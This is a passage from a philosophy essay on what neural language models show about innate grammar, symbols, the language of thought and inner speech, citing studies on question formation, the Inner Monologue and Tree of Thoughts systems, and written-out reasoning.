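Transformers did no better on questions with more text, scoring 52 per cent even after 100 million words. Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. In an earlier study, children under about four and a half scored 38 per cent, and older children, up to age six, scored 80 per cent. The children did different tasks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that children learn more from fewer words. Networks do learn the rule when they train on far more text. GPT-2, an older transformer trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 per cent on questions, and the recent model GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on every type of sentence in the test.

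Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested even rarer constructions, such as "Which letter did Anna file without reading?", where one question phrase is the object of two verbs. Bazin and colleagues say that networks trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children did hardly better than chance on such sentences. They conclude that results from small models don't refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They add that the results don't confirm it either, since the models' failure doesn't show that every learner without innate grammar would fail.

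An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this caution. They first trained some networks to connect words according to the grammatical structure of the sentence. These networks did better on general tests of grammar, and on questions and reflexives, but not on islands. So the gap between networks and children isn't simply due to a lack of built-in structure, at least of this kind.

Networks that learn from text also skip part of the child's task, because they receive units that recur exactly, whereas children have to find words in continuous sound. Experiments with text therefore can't test Dupre's suspicion that people impose even this division into recurring units on what they hear. On the other hand, children can often see what people are talking about, and the people who talk to them point, gesture and respond to them. If a small network someday matches a five-year-old, it will show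 that a general learner can learn the grammar from text, but not that children learn it the same way.

### Whether the networks contain symbols

Dupre would count a network with recurring symbols as a symbolic system, so its success with grammar would support his view. Researchers can now look for such symbols. They check whether they can read a grammatical property, such as whether the subject is plural, from the network's activity, then erase or change that information to see whether the network behaves differently. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects, so the model had been using it.

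Futrell and Mahowald point out that some of these representations also generalise across languages. This matters for the identification hypothesis because Dupre's defence of it requires speakers of English and Japanese to have the same grammar. He takes that grammar to be innate, but the networks are some evidence that a system could learn a partly common one. However, a network that learns several languages can reuse what it learns from one for another, whereas children who hear only Japanese would have to arrive at the common grammar separately from children who hear only English.

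A symbol must also combine with others without changing. Millière and Buckner report that when a passage says Anna lives in Paris and Ben lives in Rome, some language models keep track of these facts by adding one tag to the representations of Anna and Paris and a different tag to those of Ben and Rome. The tags have their own dimensions within the network's activity, so a later layer can respond to a tag separately from the person or city it marks. Combining representations in this way is less like mixing paint than Dupre suggests.

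In another experiment, a transformer learned to work out the values of variables in short programs, where x might get its value from y, and y from z. It relied at first on shortcuts specific to particular content, but later developed a general method that worked for any variables and values. If children's minds can change in this way, they needn't start with grammatical categories, though Dupre thinks they must. But the programs were artificial, and Millière and Buckner think it is complicated to extend the finding to models that learn from ordinary text.

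Other evidence suggests that what networks learn is not fully symbolic. In tests with made-up training data, standard transformers used familiar words in new positions almost perfectly, but failed almost completely on sentences nested more deeply than any in training. They did significantly better on those sentences when researchers removed misleading patterns from the data. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello represents the board, but apparently relies on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Language models can develop a general procedure for judging syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion.

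According to Dupre, only a system whose symbols stay the same can guarantee that it will treat new cases like old ones. A procedure that other knowledge can override offers no such guarantee. But people also make mistakes of this kind, since they are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they find its conclusion believable. Dupre could say that people's competence is strictly rule-governed and that their beliefs interfere with their performance. Someone who thinks that networks contain symbols could then say the same about networks. If both sides can explain mistakes this way, behaviour alone can hardly show that a system lacks symbols.

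Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, an essay that began to circulate in early 2025, argues that the human brain supports something between the two. Fodor's "classical" language of thought is digital, like the strings of digits in an ordinary computer. A "nonclassical" one would also have parts that act like subjects and predicates, but its representations wouldn't be digital, and the brain would respond to many of their features besides grammatical structure. The argument runs roughly as follows:

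1. Any language of thought needs hardware that can process its representations.
2. In people, this hardware is the nervous system.
3. The nervous system processes nondigital representations in nondigital ways.
4. Therefore, if people have a language of thought, it is nonclassical.

Piccinini also thinks the evidence supports a language of thought only for a narrow range of thinking, close to the inner talk people notice in themselves. This would leave little of Fodor's Mentalese.

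Defenders of Fodor often reply that neuroscience describes only how the brain implements its symbols, just as the physics of a chip doesn't show which program it is running. Piccinini answers that hardware limits which programs can run. This is a good answer, but it is less damaging to Dupre than it first appears, because language models, whose units also have graded levels of activity, can come close to following rules over symbols. A nondigital brain might come equally close. Whether it contained symbols would then be partly a matter of definition, and we can't learn how close real neurons come by studying transformers.

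### What learning from language supplies

In their 2026 paper on language and human-like intelligence, Lupyan and two colleagues use language models to support the claim that public language can extend a mind. They argue that words are compact representations of ideas that people have refined over generations. Few people could invent number words, for example, but nearly everyone can learn them, and a vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions. A network trained to predict text also learns them, along with much of what people know about causes and how things look.

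Lupyan and colleagues point out that networks are hardly systematic before they train on language and become so through the training. This counts against the view that a learner must already be systematic to acquire a language. It doesn't show that language in particular makes minds systematic, because an untrained network can do almost nothing, and another kind of data might have the same effect. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to compare networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data. They predict that networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. Even if these networks did struggle, the reason might be that text records the results of people's thinking, rather than that it records them in words.

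Lupyan and colleagues also use language models to answer Fedorenko's brain-imaging evidence. A model probably uses quite different mechanisms to make verbs agree with subjects than to diagnose patients. But it learned both abilities from text, so it would be a mistake to call its medical ability independent of language. Similarly, human reasoning could depend on what people have learned through language even if it takes place outside the brain's language areas. This would support the thesis that language shapes thought, but Lupyan and colleagues say explicitly that it wouldn't make language the medium of thinking.

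Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, suggests using a language model as the inner speech of a larger system. By itself, a model that has only learned to predict text has no stable goals and no memory of earlier conversations. But it can describe a problem in words, break it into steps and give instructions to other networks. Buckner sees this as a way to build Smolensky's "conscious rule interpreter", since the model processes sentences one word at a time while other networks recognise patterns quickly and in parallel.

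Google built a robot system called Inner Monologue, in which one network describes the scene in words, another reports whether an action succeeded, and a language model reads these reports and plans the next step. In a simulated task, a person asked the system to put coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour. The model wrote down a goal for each block, such as "yellow block in blue bowl", and checked off the goals one by one. In another case, the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted to the system that this was why it had failed. The model then proposed looking for a lighter block.

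The words in this system are essential because the descriptions are the planner's only source of information about the blocks. Carruthers once proposed that sentences combine information from separate systems in the human mind, and the robot shows that this arrangement can work. But the engineers chose to connect its parts with English. The parts of a brain may exchange information in other ways, and the later experiments on how people find their bearings gave little evidence that they need sentences to do it.

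Buckner's other main example is Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 system that writes out several possible next steps, judges them and abandons the hopeless ones. Researchers tested it on a game in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player could multiply 10 − 4 by 13 − 9. The language model GPT-4 solved 7.3 per cent of these problems unaided and 74 per cent as part of the system. Some of the improvement must come from comparing alternatives and going back, which a system could also do with diagrams or bare numbers.

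### Whether written-out reasoning does the work

Developers now train many language models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner report that these models consistently do better on reasoning tasks than models that answer at once. Part of the explanation is that a transformer can perform only a limited series of operations before it produces the next word, and some problems require a longer series. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so writing out the reasoning lets it continue the computation.

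The steps a model writes before its answer may help for reasons other than what they mean to a reader. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and logic of these steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. In some experiments, models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. In long multiplication on paper, by contrast, a wrong digit usually leads to a wrong answer because later steps use it. The models may have used the text in a way a reader can't see, or may have benefited only from the extra computation.

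These findings show that a fluent chain of reasoning can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer, though some chains may well carry results that later steps need. They also suggest that inner speech might help thinking by giving other processes more time or something to respond to, even when the sentences don't state the reasoning that leads to the conclusion. This possibility is easy to miss in the debate about inner speech, where philosophers usually ask whether silent words are thoughts or only express them.

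People depend on words less than these models do. The models carry their work from one step to the next through the text they have produced, so they have to write something down when a problem is long enough. A human brain stays active even when the person isn't saying anything, aloud or silently. S.A. and G.S., who had severe aphasia, could still find rules.
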